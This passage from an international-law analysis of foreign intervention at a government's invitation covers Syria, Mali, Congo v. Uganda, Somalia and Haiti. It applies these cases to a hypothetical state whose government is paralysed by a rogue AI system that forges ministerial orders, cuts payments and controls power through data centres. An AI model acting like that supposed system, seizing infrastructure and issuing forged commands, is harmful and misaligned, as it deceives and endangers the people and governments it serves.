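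Corten also thinks it misleading to say that the Wiesbaden resolution treats both sides alike. Under customary law, help for a government is presumed lawful and help for rebels is presumed unlawful, so whoever challenges an invited operation has to show that it violates self-determination. The resolution has exceptions for humanitarian aid, for measures that the UN recommends or authorises, and for continuing technical or economic aid that is unlikely to substantially affect the outcome of the war.

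### Assad's request to Russia

By the summer of 2015 Assad's forces fully controlled well under a third of Syria's territory. In July he admitted in a speech that the army was short of soldiers and had to give up some areas to keep others. But he held Damascus, the coast and most of the large cities, and probably more than half of the people still in the country lived under his government. Syria's diplomats at the UN took his instructions. None of his opponents could claim as much. Islamic State ruled a large area, much of it desert, and the other rebels belonged to hundreds of separate groups. Assad would have failed a test that required him to rule most of the territory, but under the more lenient standard for established governments he still had the authority to invite foreign intervention.

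Syria's invitation to Russia was better in form than most. In October 2015 Russia told the Security Council that Assad had requested help against Islamic State and other terrorist groups, and Syria confirmed this in its own letter. An agreement signed in August had already given Russia free and indefinite use of the Hmeimim air base, near Latakia.

The abstention rule is the greater obstacle. The Red Cross had classified the fighting as a non-international armed conflict since July 2012, so Syria was well past the level of riots. The text of the Wiesbaden resolution barred Russia from sending an air force to help one side. Russia described its enemies as terrorists rather than defending a right to take sides. But according to the University of Navarra's *Russia's military infrastructure in a changing Syria*, it was apparent from the outset that Russia was mainly bombing rebels who opposed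 Assad.

Corten argues that a justification of this sort supports the rule, since a state that felt free to join a civil war would not need to call it something else. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Russia gave up very little by calling rebels terrorists, and Corten accepts that others read such statements as political rather than as expressions of legal belief. Still, Russia's critics also focused on whom it was fighting. In early October the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Qatar jointly complained that Russian strikes were hitting the opposition and civilians instead of Islamic State. They did not say that Assad lacked the power to invite Russia. Their complaint fits the purpose test, under which the lawfulness of an invited operation depends on its purpose.

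Russia could also have claimed to be countering foreign help for the rebels, since the United States, Turkey and several Gulf states had armed them. But Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah were already fighting for Assad, so the rebels' backers could have made the same claim about their own help. Once outsiders are supplying both sides, each can present its help as a response to someone else's, and the exception for counter-intervention no longer restrains anyone.

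The Wiesbaden text is too broad if taken literally. Islamic State wanted to overthrow the existing order, which made it an insurgent movement under the resolution's definition, so outside states should have refused to help even Iraq against it in 2014, a conclusion few states accepted. The rule probably describes the law better where the rebels have a real claim to represent part of the population, but the government asking for help will always deny that they do.

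### Governments that went around Assad

In November 2012 Syrian opposition groups meeting in Qatar formed the National Coalition. The Gulf monarchies and France recognised it within days as the representative of the Syrian people, and Britain and the United States soon did the same. The Arab League gave it Syria's seat at a summit in March 2013.

Recognising a group as a "representative of the people" does not necessarily mean recognising it as a government. In July 2011 Britain recognised the Libyan rebels' council as Libya's sole governmental authority and expelled the old regime's diplomats, but it never went that far with the Syrian alliance. France called the alliance the future provisional government, which implied it was not yet one. The alliance's leaders lived mostly abroad and ruled almost nothing inside Syria, and Assad's officials kept the country's seat at the UN. The recognitions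 probably neither allowed the alliance to invite foreign troops nor stopped Assad from doing so.

The American-led campaign against Islamic State reached Syria in September 2014, a year before Russia intervened. The United States invoked self-defence, on the ground that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory. It did not seek Assad's consent or rely on an invitation from the opposition. When Germany joined in December 2015, it told the Security Council that Islamic State held land over which the Syrian government did not "at this time exercise effective control". Here the phrase described a place rather than a government, so Assad could be the ruler of Syria and still have no control over Raqqa, the group's main city there.

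Syria protested that it had not requested the American-led coalition's operations and that operations without its consent violated its sovereignty. In November 2015 the Security Council, in Resolution 2249, called on states to take all necessary measures against Islamic State in compliance with international law. The Council did not specify whether this required Assad's agreement, so Russia and the coalition both continued their operations. Assad's permission was very useful to Russia, but his refusal did not keep other states out. A government weakened by an AI failure could be in the same position, with neighbours that welcome its consent but have other arguments for intervening if it refuses.

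### The bases after Assad

Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels entered Damascus. Like Hadi, he ended up in the capital of the state that had intervened for him, but Russia did not claim that he could still speak for Syria. His army had dissolved, and his prime minister had stayed behind to hand over the ministries. Ahmad al-Sharaa, who had led the rebel alliance, became president the following month. Kurdish-led forces still held the north-east, but no other body claimed to govern the whole country. Russia soon began negotiating with the new leadership.

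In 2017 Assad's government granted Russia the naval base at Tartus, and extended its use of Hmeimim, for 49 years. Assad's departure did not end these agreements, because a state keeps its obligations when its government changes, a principle that Taft's award relied on. Al-Sharaa said in Moscow in October 2025 that Syria respected its past agreements with Russia.

But the new government also inherited the state's right to withdraw consent, even consent given by treaty. The treaty may still determine what Syria owes Russia for ending the arrangement early, but the government in power decides whether the troops can remain.

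Assad's invitation to bomb his enemies differs from the leases because those enemies included al-Sharaa's own fighters. The invitation could hardly have remained valid after they won, so a Russian air strike in Syria in 2025 would have needed a new request from Damascus.

Russia had around 21 bases and 93 outposts in Syria before Assad's fall, according to UNITED24 Media's *Syria moves to reclaim Russian bases turning them into army training hubs*. Within days of his fall it was leaving smaller positions, but The Moscow Times' *Russia Not Evacuating Key Air, Naval Bases in Syria* (2024) reported no sign of departure from Hmeimim or Tartus. Militarnyi's *Syria to Turn Russian Bases into Army Training Centers* reports that through 2025 the new authorities limited Russian movement outside the bases and at times kept certain ships out of Tartus. Flights to Hmeimim resumed in October 2025 after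 a pause of several months. In January 2026, Russian troops began to leave their base at Qamishli airport as government forces advanced in the north-east, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

For some twenty months, much of the evidence that Syria's new government consented to the Russian presence came from its conduct. Its restrictions on the Russians strengthen the inference of consent, because they show that the Syrian authorities knew what the Russians were doing and set terms for it. But a new government with a shattered army may tolerate foreign troops because it cannot remove them, and an outsider would struggle to tell reluctant permission from helplessness.

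A memorandum of 9 August 2026 clarified the future of Russia's bases in Syria. *Syria says deal agreed on future of Russian bases* (Sexton, 2026) reported that Syria would take over Hmeimim airport and the commercial berth at Tartus, while the military facilities would become joint training centres. The Syrian foreign ministry expected the transition to take no more than three months. Russia's foreign ministry confirmed the deal two days later, according to Al Majalla's *Russia bids farewell to its last strongholds in Syria*.

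Accounts differ on what Russia gave up. Sexton concluded that Russia would effectively no longer have military outposts in Syria. But Ynetnews' *Russia to retain forces in Syria as Hmeimim, Tartous become joint training* (2026) cites a Syrian source who said Russian troops would stay. TRENDS's *The Syria-Russia Bases Agreement* describes the memorandum as a framework of intent under which a limited number of Russian specialists remain. Either way, the new government has agreed to a Russian presence for a purpose it chose.

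The three months ran out around 9 November, and it is unclear whether the two governments met the deadline. Syria's state news agency was still reporting early steps in August and September. Deeb reported talks on the airport on 13 August (*Syria's GACA delegation discusses Latakia Airport handover from Russian side*, 2026). Hadawe reported that the foreign minister met Russian officials there on 18 September to review progress (*Al-Shaibani tours Latakia Intl Airport, reviews implementation of Syria-Russia MoU*, 2026). Ten days later, Jeles wrote that work on the airport had begun, with no date for the first flights, and that the military sites were still to be converted (*Syria begins rehabilitation of Latakia airport as part of aviation recovery plan*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced completion by early December.

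Missing the three-month deadline would not by itself mean that Russian troops were in Syria without its consent, because the deadline was for converting the bases, not for leaving the country. Continued talks would also be evidence that Syria tolerated the delay. An emergency invitation should be stricter and state whether the foreign team must leave if its work is unfinished by the deadline.

A new government can also give consent that the old one refused. Syria joined the American-led coalition against Islamic State in November 2025, eleven months after the fall of the president who had protested against the coalition's air strikes. Syria's later consent does not make the 2014 strikes lawful retroactively. If the example state's cabinet fell while foreign specialists were at work, the new government could keep them, send them home or change their task, and the specialists would need to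 find out quickly which it wanted.

### Losing the systems but keeping the territory

The example state's government still holds all its territory, its police patrol every town, and no rebel group exists. But it cannot pay the police, send orders that anyone can trust, or decide which districts have electricity. Effective control covers institutions as well as territory, so a lawyer might argue that it is no longer the government. Lie's version of the test gives this argument some support, because it refers to a government's ability to use the state's resources. The guards at the data centres are also obeying a message that the interior minister may never have sent. If effective control means that people follow the government's orders, it is hard to see how a government has it when the AI system writes the orders.

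The best reply is that the test of effective control is meant to identify who governs a country, and here there is no other candidate. Taft gave weight to the absence of any rival claim to power in Costa Rica. The AI system has cut off payments and electricity, but it does not claim to be the government and no one accepts it as one. The guards obey the message because they believe it came from their minister, which is evidence that he still has authority, although he has lost the means to use it. If a government lost its legal status whenever its computers failed, a hostile state could unseat it by sabotage and then recognise a more cooperative government.

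The researcher Kheder Khaddour described in 2015 how Assad's government kept paying many public employees in areas that Syrian rebels had taken, which kept those employees dependent on the state. The payments helped Assad keep some authority where he had no soldiers. Losing a payment system is therefore more serious than a map of territorial control would suggest, but controlling the payments does not make someone the government of those areas.

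The reply is convincing for the first days or weeks but weakens with time, because unpaid police eventually go home and mayors or local militias begin to rule in the government's place. The government is then losing control in the ordinary sense, over people and territory. Until then, the example state's cabinet can still issue a valid invitation. It should do so on paper and have its ambassadors confirm it in person, since its status as the government doesn't prove that a particular message is genuine.

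### Whether a rogue AI system can be a side in a civil war

If the cabinet does invite the forty specialists and 150 soldiers, the abstention rule seems not to bar them. The rule protects a people's choice of government, and a rogue AI system is not a people and has no right to choose one. The system's behaviour also does not fit the Wiesbaden definition of civil war, which requires an insurgent movement or competing groups. On this argument, foreign states may freely help the government against the system, and the rule applies only if the country's human population splits into opposing armed groups.

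That follows from the text, but it covers only the target of the operation. Corten argues that an invited intervention must respect self-determination in its "object and effects", whether or not there is an armed conflict. Foreign specialists who run the payment system will decide which ministries and provinces get money first. If the president is in a bitter dispute with parliament, or an election is a month away, those decisions could keep the president in office without any fighting. People in districts that still have electricity under the AI system's pattern of cuts may oppose a shutdown that the rest of the country wants.

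Russia said it was fighting terrorism in Syria, but many of its bombs fell on Assad's other opponents. A government could similarly blame a strike by grid workers or an army mutiny on the AI system and ask for foreign soldiers to deal with the malfunction. The helping state would have trouble checking this claim, because a real mutiny can look the same from outside as soldiers obeying a forged order. The reason for the strict ban on taking part in civil wars therefore still applies when there is no armed opposition, even though the ban itself does not, and the helping state should make sure that its soldiers are guarding machines and not suppressing people.

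If armed camps form after the foreigners arrive, the Wiesbaden resolution would apply to the specialists as well as the soldiers, because it bans sending technicians. Its exception for continuing technical aid might allow work that keeps power flowing to the whole country, but would hardly cover anyone who controls the payment of the army's wages. The invitation could require the soldiers to leave once organised fighting begins, and limit the remaining specialists to restoring electricity and water on equal terms in areas held by either side.

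## Mali: an interim government, a junta and the withdrawal of consent

In January 2013 an unelected interim president of Mali asked France for soldiers, and they arrived the same day. In 2021 a military junta brought in Russian fighters instead. It then withdrew Mali's consent to the other foreign forces, telling France to leave in 2022 and the United Nations in 2023, and both went.

### The request of January 2013

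Early in 2012, Tuareg separatists from the National Movement for the Liberation of Azawad (MNLA) seized much of northern Mali alongside jihadist groups, including al-Qaeda's North African branch. On 22 March, soldiers angry about the conduct of the war overthrew the elected president, Amadou Toumani Touré. The MNLA declared the north independent on 6 April. The African Union and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) rejected the declaration, but they also suspended Mali because of the coup. The jihadists soon drove their separatist allies out of the main northern towns.

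Under an agreement that ECOWAS brokered in April, the coup leaders handed the presidency to the speaker of parliament, Dioncounda Traoré, but kept some of their power. In December 2012 soldiers loyal to the coup leader arrested the prime minister, who resigned on television hours later. That month Security Council Resolution 2085 authorised an African-led force to help Mali recover the north. The force was still months from being ready when the jihadists advanced south in January, and France launched Operation Serval on the 11th.

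France told the United Nations that it was answering Traoré's request for help against "terrorist elements from the north". Its foreign minister also mentioned self-defence and the Security Council's resolutions. The operation's legality depended mainly on the invitation, because France did not say which state had committed an armed attack on Mali, and Resolution 2085 had authorised the African force, not France.

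Few states objected to the French operation, although many had doubted for months that anyone in Bamako, the capital, could speak for Mali. In *Intervention by Invitation*, Corten explains this by a change in the Security Council's position. In March 2012 the Council condemned both the mutinous soldiers and the rebels, and in December it still thought that foreign troops needed its authorisation. On 10 January 2013, the day before the French operation, its members called on states to help Mali's forces against terrorist groups. In April, Resolution 2100 welcomed the French action "at the request of the transitional authorities of Mali". Corten calls this pragmatism rather than formal legal logic, and reconciles the two positions by saying that the Council saw the interim government as returning to constitutional rule.

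Who the enemy was probably mattered more than the president's standing. Many of the jihadists were foreigners, and al-Qaeda had few defenders at the UN. The MNLA, the group with the strongest claim to represent some Malians, supported the French operation and dropped its demand for independence, so states could approve of the operation without choosing between two Malian political movements. Traoré's request might have received much less support if he had wanted help against the MNLA alone.

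### The purpose test and the terrorist label

Scholars have used Mali to support the purpose test, under which a government may invite foreign troops to fight international terrorists or to counter another state's help for rebels, but not to settle a political contest among its own people. France's behaviour fits the test well. ECOWAS had spoken of using force to preserve Mali's territorial integrity, which would have made suppressing a secession a sufficient reason to intervene. France never relied on that reason alone and repeatedly cited terrorism.

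Corten himself prefers to ask about an intervention's "object and effects", since an intervening state's real purpose is hard to prove. This test is better, but Mali is a less clear example under it, because Serval at least partly restored the government's authority over territory that separatists had declared independent. The best answer to this objection is that the jihadists had already defeated the separatists, so France did not decide the separatists' dispute with the government.

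The obvious objection is that a government can call any opponent a terrorist. No universally accepted definition of terrorism exists, and as Syria showed, the government and its ally will usually apply the label themselves. One safeguard is to rely on the Security Council's sanctions lists instead of the government's description. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), the al-Qaeda affiliate that now dominates the insurgency in Mali, has been on the Council's list since 2018. But relying on the lists does not separate groups that fight side by side. In 2026 JNIM attacked together with the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a coalition that has united the Tuareg separatists since 2024. An air strike on JNIM may well hit the FLA, whose cause France treated as compatible with its own in 2013.

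### From France to Russia

Colonel Assimi Goïta led the coup that removed President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020. In May 2021 he forced out the interim president, Bah Ndaw, and took the post himself. Fighters from the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, arrived at the end of that year. Mali's government said at the time that they were Russian instructors. It has never published its contract with Wagner.

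France announced in February 2022 that it would withdraw its troops over four to six months. Goïta's government replied that it wanted them out without delay, but President Emmanuel Macron refused to hurry. In May, Mali ended the agreements on the status of French and other European troops with immediate effect, and gave six months' notice that it would end a 2014 defence treaty. France called the decision unjustified and kept to its own timetable. The last French troops left in August 2022, according to Obadare's *Mali Is the Linchpin of West Africa*.

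The UN mission had been in Mali since 2013. In June 2023 Mali's foreign minister told the Security Council that the mission should leave without delay, and on 30 June the Council ended its mandate and gave it until the end of the year to withdraw. The Council could in principle have refused, because it had created the mission under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to act without a state's agreement. But thousands of peacekeepers could hardly have worked in a country whose army wanted them gone.

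Denmark's experience shows most clearly how outsiders treated the junta. In January 2022 about a hundred Danish special forces soldiers arrived to join a European task force. Goïta's government said it had not agreed to the deployment and told them to leave. Denmark replied that it had a clear invitation, and its foreign minister complained about the coup generals, but the soldiers went home within days.

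The simplest explanation for this obedience is that Goïta's government had effective control. It ruled the capital and commanded the army, and no rival claimed to be the government of Mali. When European states condemned Wagner's arrival in December 2021, they objected to the cost and to the fighters' record of abuses, but they did not argue that a junta lacked the power to invite foreign forces. France would have found that argument especially hard to make. It had entered Mali at the request of an unelected president and stayed through two coups, so it had long relied on the toleration of whoever held power in Bamako.

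The contrast with 2012, when African organisations refused to accept a junta as legitimate, is still striking. The difference may be that the earlier junta had agreed to hand over power within weeks, which gave outsiders someone better to deal with, whereas by 2022 there was only Goïta. Obeying a government's order to leave also requires less confidence in it than sending troops at its request, as the dispute over Emirati forces in Yemen suggested.

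### How consent ends

In *Intervention and Consent*, Lieblich separates the question of who has the capacity to consent from questions about the dealings between the consenting party and the outsider, such as whether the consent was genuine and how it can end. He finds the law on the second group much more settled. The main authority on ending consent is *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), in which the International Court of Justice ruled on Uganda's operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

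Laurent-Désiré Kabila took power in the Congo in May 1997 and let Ugandan troops pursue anti-Ugandan rebels near the border. In April 1998 the Congo and Uganda signed a protocol on border security. Kabila then fell out with his foreign allies. On 28 July he announced that he had ended the Rwandan military presence, and that this marked the end of the presence of all foreign forces in the country. Uganda argued that he meant only the Rwandans, and that the Congo would have had to formally denounce the protocol to expel Ugandan troops.

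The judges rejected the argument about form. Kabila's permission was older than the protocol, so he could withdraw it at any time without further formalities. They found his statement ambiguous but did not need to interpret it, because the Congo accused Uganda of invasion at a summit in Victoria Falls on 7 and 8 August. That public accusation was enough to end any remaining consent by the close of the summit.

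This reasoning leaves some room for argument when the permission itself comes from a treaty, as it partly did for France in Mali. The treaty may then require notice, but the troops' right to remain can end before the treaty does, as with the Russian bases in Syria.

The ICJ did not say how quickly invited troops must leave. It did not need to, because Uganda's army was still advancing, taking Beni, Bunia and Watsa in August and attacking Kisangani on 1 September. A force that has stopped operations and is preparing to leave is in a different position. Practice varies widely. The UN mission had six months to leave Mali, while the Emirates left Yemen within days. The most defensible rule is probably that troops must stop operations at once, except to protect themselves, and leave as fast as safety allows. France took six months from its own announcement, and Mali could fairly say that this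 was slower than it had asked.

A state that agrees to a timetable for foreign forces to leave does not necessarily consent to their presence in the meantime. The Lusaka ceasefire agreement of July 1999 provided for foreign forces to leave the Congo within 180 days, and Uganda argued that this amounted to consent until then. The majority of the International Court of Justice disagreed, finding that the Congo had accepted a process for ending the foreign presence without accepting that the presence was lawful. *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* takes the opposite view, that the Congo had consented on the terms of the withdrawal agreements.

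His view makes sense for an orderly departure, since a state that signs a withdrawal schedule knows the troops will be there until the schedule ends. The majority's view is better suited to a country under partial occupation, which should be able to negotiate its occupier's exit without giving up its legal claims. States can avoid the dispute by stating in the agreement whether they consent to the troops staying. A later agreement expressly authorised some Ugandan troops to remain on the slopes of the Ruwenzori mountains, and the judges accepted this as consent.

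Once consent has ended, an intervening state needs another legal basis. Uganda claimed self-defence. Its High Command had resolved on 11 September 1998 to keep troops in the Congo for five reasons, including to stop a "political and administrative vacuum" from harming Uganda's security. The ICJ found that these reasons were essentially preventive and that only one responded to something that had already happened. Uganda had not reported any armed attack to the Security Council at the time, and the rebel raids it complained of were not attributable to the Congo. The court did not decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces when no state is behind them.

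Uganda had to pay heavily for staying on, but only after a long delay. In 2022 the same court ordered it to pay the Congo US$325 million for deaths and injuries, damaged property and plundered resources. Ventura, in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, gives the schedule as five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026. Because the award was for these harms, a state that overstayed but did less damage would owe much less.

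### The offensive of April 2026 and Russia's refusal to leave

After Wagner's leader died in 2023, Russia's defence ministry took over the group's operations in Mali under the name Africa Corps. Just Security's *Insurgent Offensive in Mali Exposes the Deficiencies of Junta-led Security* reports that the force became less active even as the junta's position worsened. Battles involving Russian fighters fell from 537 in 2024 to 402 in 2025. From September 2025, JNIM blockaded fuel imports, attacking more than 130 tankers.

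Before dawn on 25 April 2026, JNIM and the FLA attacked the area around Bamako and several other cities at once. The defence minister, Sadio Camara, who had done most to bring the Russians to Mali, died after an attack on his home. In the northern city of Kidal, Africa Corps agreed to withdraw under escort without a fight, reportedly after Algeria intervened. A senior Malian official told French radio that the Russians had "betrayed" Bamako, saying the regional governor had warned them three days before the assault.

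The FLA then demanded that Russia leave the whole country. SOFX's *Russia Refuses Mali Withdrawal Demand Despite African Corps Losses in Kidal* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied on 30 April that Russia would keep fighting terrorism in Mali and would "continue to provide assistance to the current government".

As a matter of consent, Russia was entitled to refuse to leave. If rebels cannot invite foreign troops, they cannot cancel a government's invitation either, however much territory they have just taken. Goïta was still in office and had not asked the Russians to go. The FLA forced them out of Kidal, but that gave it no power to withdraw Mali's consent for the rest of the country.

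The purpose of the Russian presence is harder to defend. Russia's foreign ministry said that Africa Corps had prevented a coup on 25 April, which comes close to admitting that the force was there to keep a particular government in power. The ministry also said that Ukrainian and European instructors had trained the attackers, but Obadare finds little evidence for such accusations. Because JNIM took part in the offensive, Russia has a reasonable case under the purpose test for fighting that group. Its case for fighting the FLA is weaker, and Goïta's government left its opponents few peaceful ways to test its support when it dissolved every political party in May 2025.

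Russia took a more direct part in the war after April. In June it was planning to re-equip a military camp at Kayes, in the west, and install a drone-jamming station there, according to Africa Intelligence's *Mali • Moscow reinforces security footprint* (2026). On 6 October Malian and Russian troops re-entered Kidal. The Associated Press' *Mali says its forces have retaken the northern rebel stronghold of Kidal* (2026) quotes an FLA spokesman who blamed the group's withdrawal partly on Russian air power. Goïta was still in charge in late November, when he met his military commanders to set priorities for national defence, according to Alwihda Info's *Mali : le président réunit l'ensemble du commandement militaire* (2026).

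### Depending on the invited force

Mali's government now relies on the Russians for more than combat. allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) summarises an article by Hassane Sissoko, who writes that fuel reaches the capital only in convoys that Africa Corps escorts. Mali reportedly pays with mining concessions and gold-refining deals. Sissoko takes this from another publication, so the details need some caution, but the fuel blockade is well documented.

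If the account is right, Goïta can still legally withdraw his consent, but his government might run out of fuel soon afterwards. This dependence is not coercion in the legal sense, because a government may keep a disappointing ally for lack of a better one. The official who complained of betrayal in April belonged to a government that was still fighting beside the same force in October. That government may have had few alternatives, or it may just have thought the alliance worth keeping.

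Mali's earlier expulsions were easier because it had a replacement in Wagner, which arrived before the junta ended its agreements with France. In early 2026 the United States lifted sanctions on senior Malian officials and discussed intelligence-sharing with the junta, which might one day give it another option. To keep its right to withdraw consent usable, a state should avoid letting one foreign force control an essential service, or at least keep a second provider ready.

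The terms of Mali's deal are undisclosed, so an outsider cannot tell whether Goïta approved a role for Russian bombers or simply put up with it. In the Congo case, the judges could measure Uganda's conduct against known limits, because Congo had permitted action only against rebels near the eastern border. Lieblich cites Iraq after 2004 as an example of open consent. Its government recorded its consent to foreign troops in letters annexed to Security Council resolutions.

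### Whether Mali answers for the fighters it invited

Between 27 and 31 March 2022, Malian soldiers and Wagner fighters carried out an operation in the town of Moura. UN human rights investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that over 500 people died, most of them by summary execution, and that at least 58 women and girls suffered rape or other sexual violence. Mali refused the investigators access to the site and has prosecuted nobody for the killings.

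On 20 April 2026 three organisations, including the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), took Mali to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights over operations at Moura and Hombori. FIDH's *Landmark case filed before African Court on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2026) calls it the first known case against a state for hosting and contracting private military companies.

Mali is clearly responsible for its own soldiers, but its responsibility for Wagner is less certain. Johari (2026), in *A new court case might hold Mali responsible for the mercenaries*, explains that international law generally makes a state responsible for a foreign armed group only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation. Lawyers call this test "effective control", the same term they use for the separate test of who governs a country. The test for responsibility is hard to meet when the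 chain of command is obscure and the contract is secret.

The applicants therefore rely instead on a state's duty to protect people from private parties. The African Commission, which monitors the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, has read this duty into Article 1, which requires states to give effect to the Charter's rights. It applied this duty to Nigeria's failure to regulate oil companies in Ogoniland. On this approach, the question is whether Mali tried to prevent abuses by a force it had chosen to bring in, investigated them and compensated the victims, regardless of whether it ordered the Moura killings.

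Johari argues that the power to invite a foreign force and the duty to protect people from it come from the same sovereignty. This is persuasive, particularly where the government embeds the foreign force in its own operations. But the Nigerian decision came from a commission that could only make recommendations, and it concerned companies polluting land, not fighters in a war. A judgment is probably years away, since the Court took five years to rule on Kenya's treatment of the Ogiek people.

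The question has become more pressing since Russia's government took direct control of the force. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026) found that Africa Corps air strikes on the village of Kyrnia on 15 June killed eight civilians, three of them children. About a hundred JNIM fighters were in the village, but the bombs fell away from them, outside the chief's house and on a cattle market. Russia is responsible for aircraft its own forces fly. Human Rights Watch maintains that Mali is also accountable and must investigate. An invitation may make foreign troops' presence lawful, but the host still has duties to the people they harm.

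### The example state's successor orders the specialists out

Suppose an emergency cabinet in the example state invites the forty specialists and 150 soldiers. After six weeks they have isolated one of the two data centres and are running the power grid by hand, which nobody else knows how to do. Parliament then replaces the cabinet, and the new prime minister orders them to leave although the AI system still controls the other data centre. If the new government is in charge and the order is genuine, Congo v. Uganda suggests that the order needs no special form to take effect. The neighbour could not stay merely because an uncontained system might one day threaten its own networks, since Uganda's fear of a vacuum next door did not justify its presence in the absence of an armed attack. It could warn the new prime minister that hospitals will lose power and ask for written permission to stay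 for a handover. That permission should state expressly that the specialists' presence during the handover is lawful. The original invitation should have required the specialists to train local engineers from the first day, keep written instructions in the ministry, and share every password with a local official. It should also have specified who investigates if their work injures someone, because the example state may have to answer to its own citizens for a blackout that the specialists caused.

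## Somalia and Haiti: when almost no one can speak for the state

Mali's leaders often came to power in doubtful ways, but there was always someone in Bamako who could sign an invitation and command an army. Somalia in 1992 had nobody in that position. By 2023 Haiti had an appointed prime minister but no elected national officials. The Security Council authorised foreign force in both countries under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It did so in Haiti even though the prime minister had asked for the force.

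### Somalia without a government

President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu, the Somali capital, in January 1991, and the clan militias that had driven him out then fought one another. One faction proclaimed Ali Mahdi Mohamed president, but he and the militia commander Mohamed Farah Aidid each held only part of the city. War and drought caused a famine that, by most estimates, killed at least 200,000 people.

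A state continues to exist after its government collapses. Somalia was still a UN member and Article 2(4) still protected its territory, so other states could not treat the lack of a government as permission to enter. For most of 1992 the UN tried to work with the consent of the faction leaders. Aidid took months to accept 500 Pakistani peacekeepers, who then came under attack and could do little beyond the airport. On 29 November the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wrote to the Security Council that Somalia had no government that could request or allow the use of force. He recommended that the Council act under Chapter VII. The United States had already offered to lead an operation.

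On 3 December, the Council unanimously adopted *United Nations Security Council Resolution 794* (1992). It recognised the "unique character" of the situation and determined that the human tragedy, made worse by obstacles to relief, was a threat to international peace. It authorised states to use "all necessary means" to create a secure environment for aid. The Council did not repeat Boutros-Ghali's point about the missing government, but it addressed its demands to "all parties, movements and factions", which avoided treating any of them as the government.

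The text comes closest to an invitation in a clause where the Council responds to "urgent calls from Somalia", without naming the callers. These calls are better understood as evidence that many Somalis wanted help than as consent. That evidence made the decision easier to defend, but Chapter VII does not require consent, and under the Nicaragua rule unnamed callers could not have given it.

Several Council members, including China, accepted the operation only as an exception, which helps explain the word "unique". But the Council used almost the same language about Haiti in July 1994, when it authorised an American-led force to restore President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown. In that case, the Council also had a letter from the exiled Aristide.

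### Haiti's unelected prime minister

Gunmen murdered Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, at his home on 7 July 2021. Two days earlier he had named Ariel Henry as prime minister, but Henry had not yet taken office. The acting prime minister, Claude Joseph, claimed to be in charge. The ambassadors of the United States, France and several other states publicly urged Henry to form a government, and Joseph stepped aside. Parliament could not confirm Henry because too few of its members were still in office, and the last ten senators' terms ended in January 2023.

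In October 2022, with a gang blockading the main fuel terminal and cholera spreading again, Henry and his ministers asked for the immediate deployment of a specialised foreign force. His claim to speak for Haiti rested on a decree by a president who had since died and on the approval of foreign diplomats. The Montana group, a coalition of civic groups and parties, had chosen its own interim president, Fritz Jean, and opposed the request. The UN later estimated that gangs controlled about 80 percent of the capital, Port-au-Prince.

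Still, other states dealt with Henry as head of government, Haiti's diplomats took his instructions, and nobody else ran the ministries. He could probably invite foreign forces under the lenient standard for established governments. But any doubt about his authority is uncomfortable when the armed police being sent into a city expect to shoot people there.

On 2 October 2023 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2699 by thirteen votes, with China and Russia abstaining. It authorised the Multinational Security Support mission, a Kenyan-led force outside the UN's peacekeeping system, to help the Haitian police for an initial twelve months. The Council cited Henry's request, but also determined that the situation in Haiti threatened international peace and acted under Chapter VII.

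### What the Council's authority added to the request

By the time Henry lost power, the mission's legal basis no longer depended on him. While he was abroad in early March 2024, gangs attacked prisons and the airport, and he could not get home. He announced on 11 March that he would resign, and a nine-member transitional council took office on 25 April. The first Kenyan police landed on 25 June, two months after Henry, who had asked for them, left power. Chapter VII gave the mission a legal basis even if, as a critic could have argued, Haiti had never validly consented.

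Security Council authorisation also settles whether an intervention is lawful, even for states that do not accept the inviter as the government. An invitation alone would not convince them, but UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A state that thought Henry a usurper could therefore send police to Haiti without endorsing him.

The Council could also set conditions that Henry was in no position to demand. Resolution 2699 gave the mission an end date and required reporting, human rights safeguards and proper wastewater treatment. The wastewater requirement mattered because UN peacekeepers had brought cholera to Haiti in 2010.

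Even after the Council approved the mission, Kenya needed a Haitian official's signature to send its police. Kenya's High Court blocked the deployment in January 2024 because Kenyan law allowed the government to send police abroad only under a reciprocal agreement with the host country. Henry was in Nairobi to sign that agreement when the gangs attacked. In Somalia in 1992, nobody could have signed such an agreement for the state.

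By September 2025 the mission had only about 1,000 of its planned 2,500 personnel. On 30 September the Council adopted Resolution 2793, which replaced it with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,500 uniformed personnel. China, Russia and Pakistan abstained. Haiti's transitional council supported the change. But the new force could also conduct operations against gangs independently of the Haitian police, so the Council had moved some way from supporting a government's request towards acting in the government's place.

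### Two foreign forces in late 2026

Haiti's authority to invite intervention is no stronger now than it was under Henry. The transitional council's term ended in February 2026, leaving the prime minister it had appointed, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, to govern without a president or a parliament. In October, officials indefinitely postponed elections that were due to begin on 13 December, according to Jamaica Observer's *Crisis-stricken Haiti postpones elections* (2026). The country last voted in 2016. The Haitian lawyer Saint-Louis (2026) argues in *L'administration du Premier ministre de facto Alix Didier Fils-Aimé a pris fin* that the prime minister's administration has already ended, since the main task of such a transitional government is to organise elections.

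The Gang Suppression Force has a mandate until March 2027, but it had only 1,563 personnel in mid-October 2026. On 18 October gang members abducted four Salvadoran aviation technicians serving with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *El Salvador's Troops Are Fighting Haiti's Gangs. Who Is Protecting Civilians?* reports that President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador first sent a hundred special forces soldiers to rescue them. After a call between Bukele and Fils-Aimé on 28 October, El Salvador announced that it would deploy more than 2,000 troops in total.

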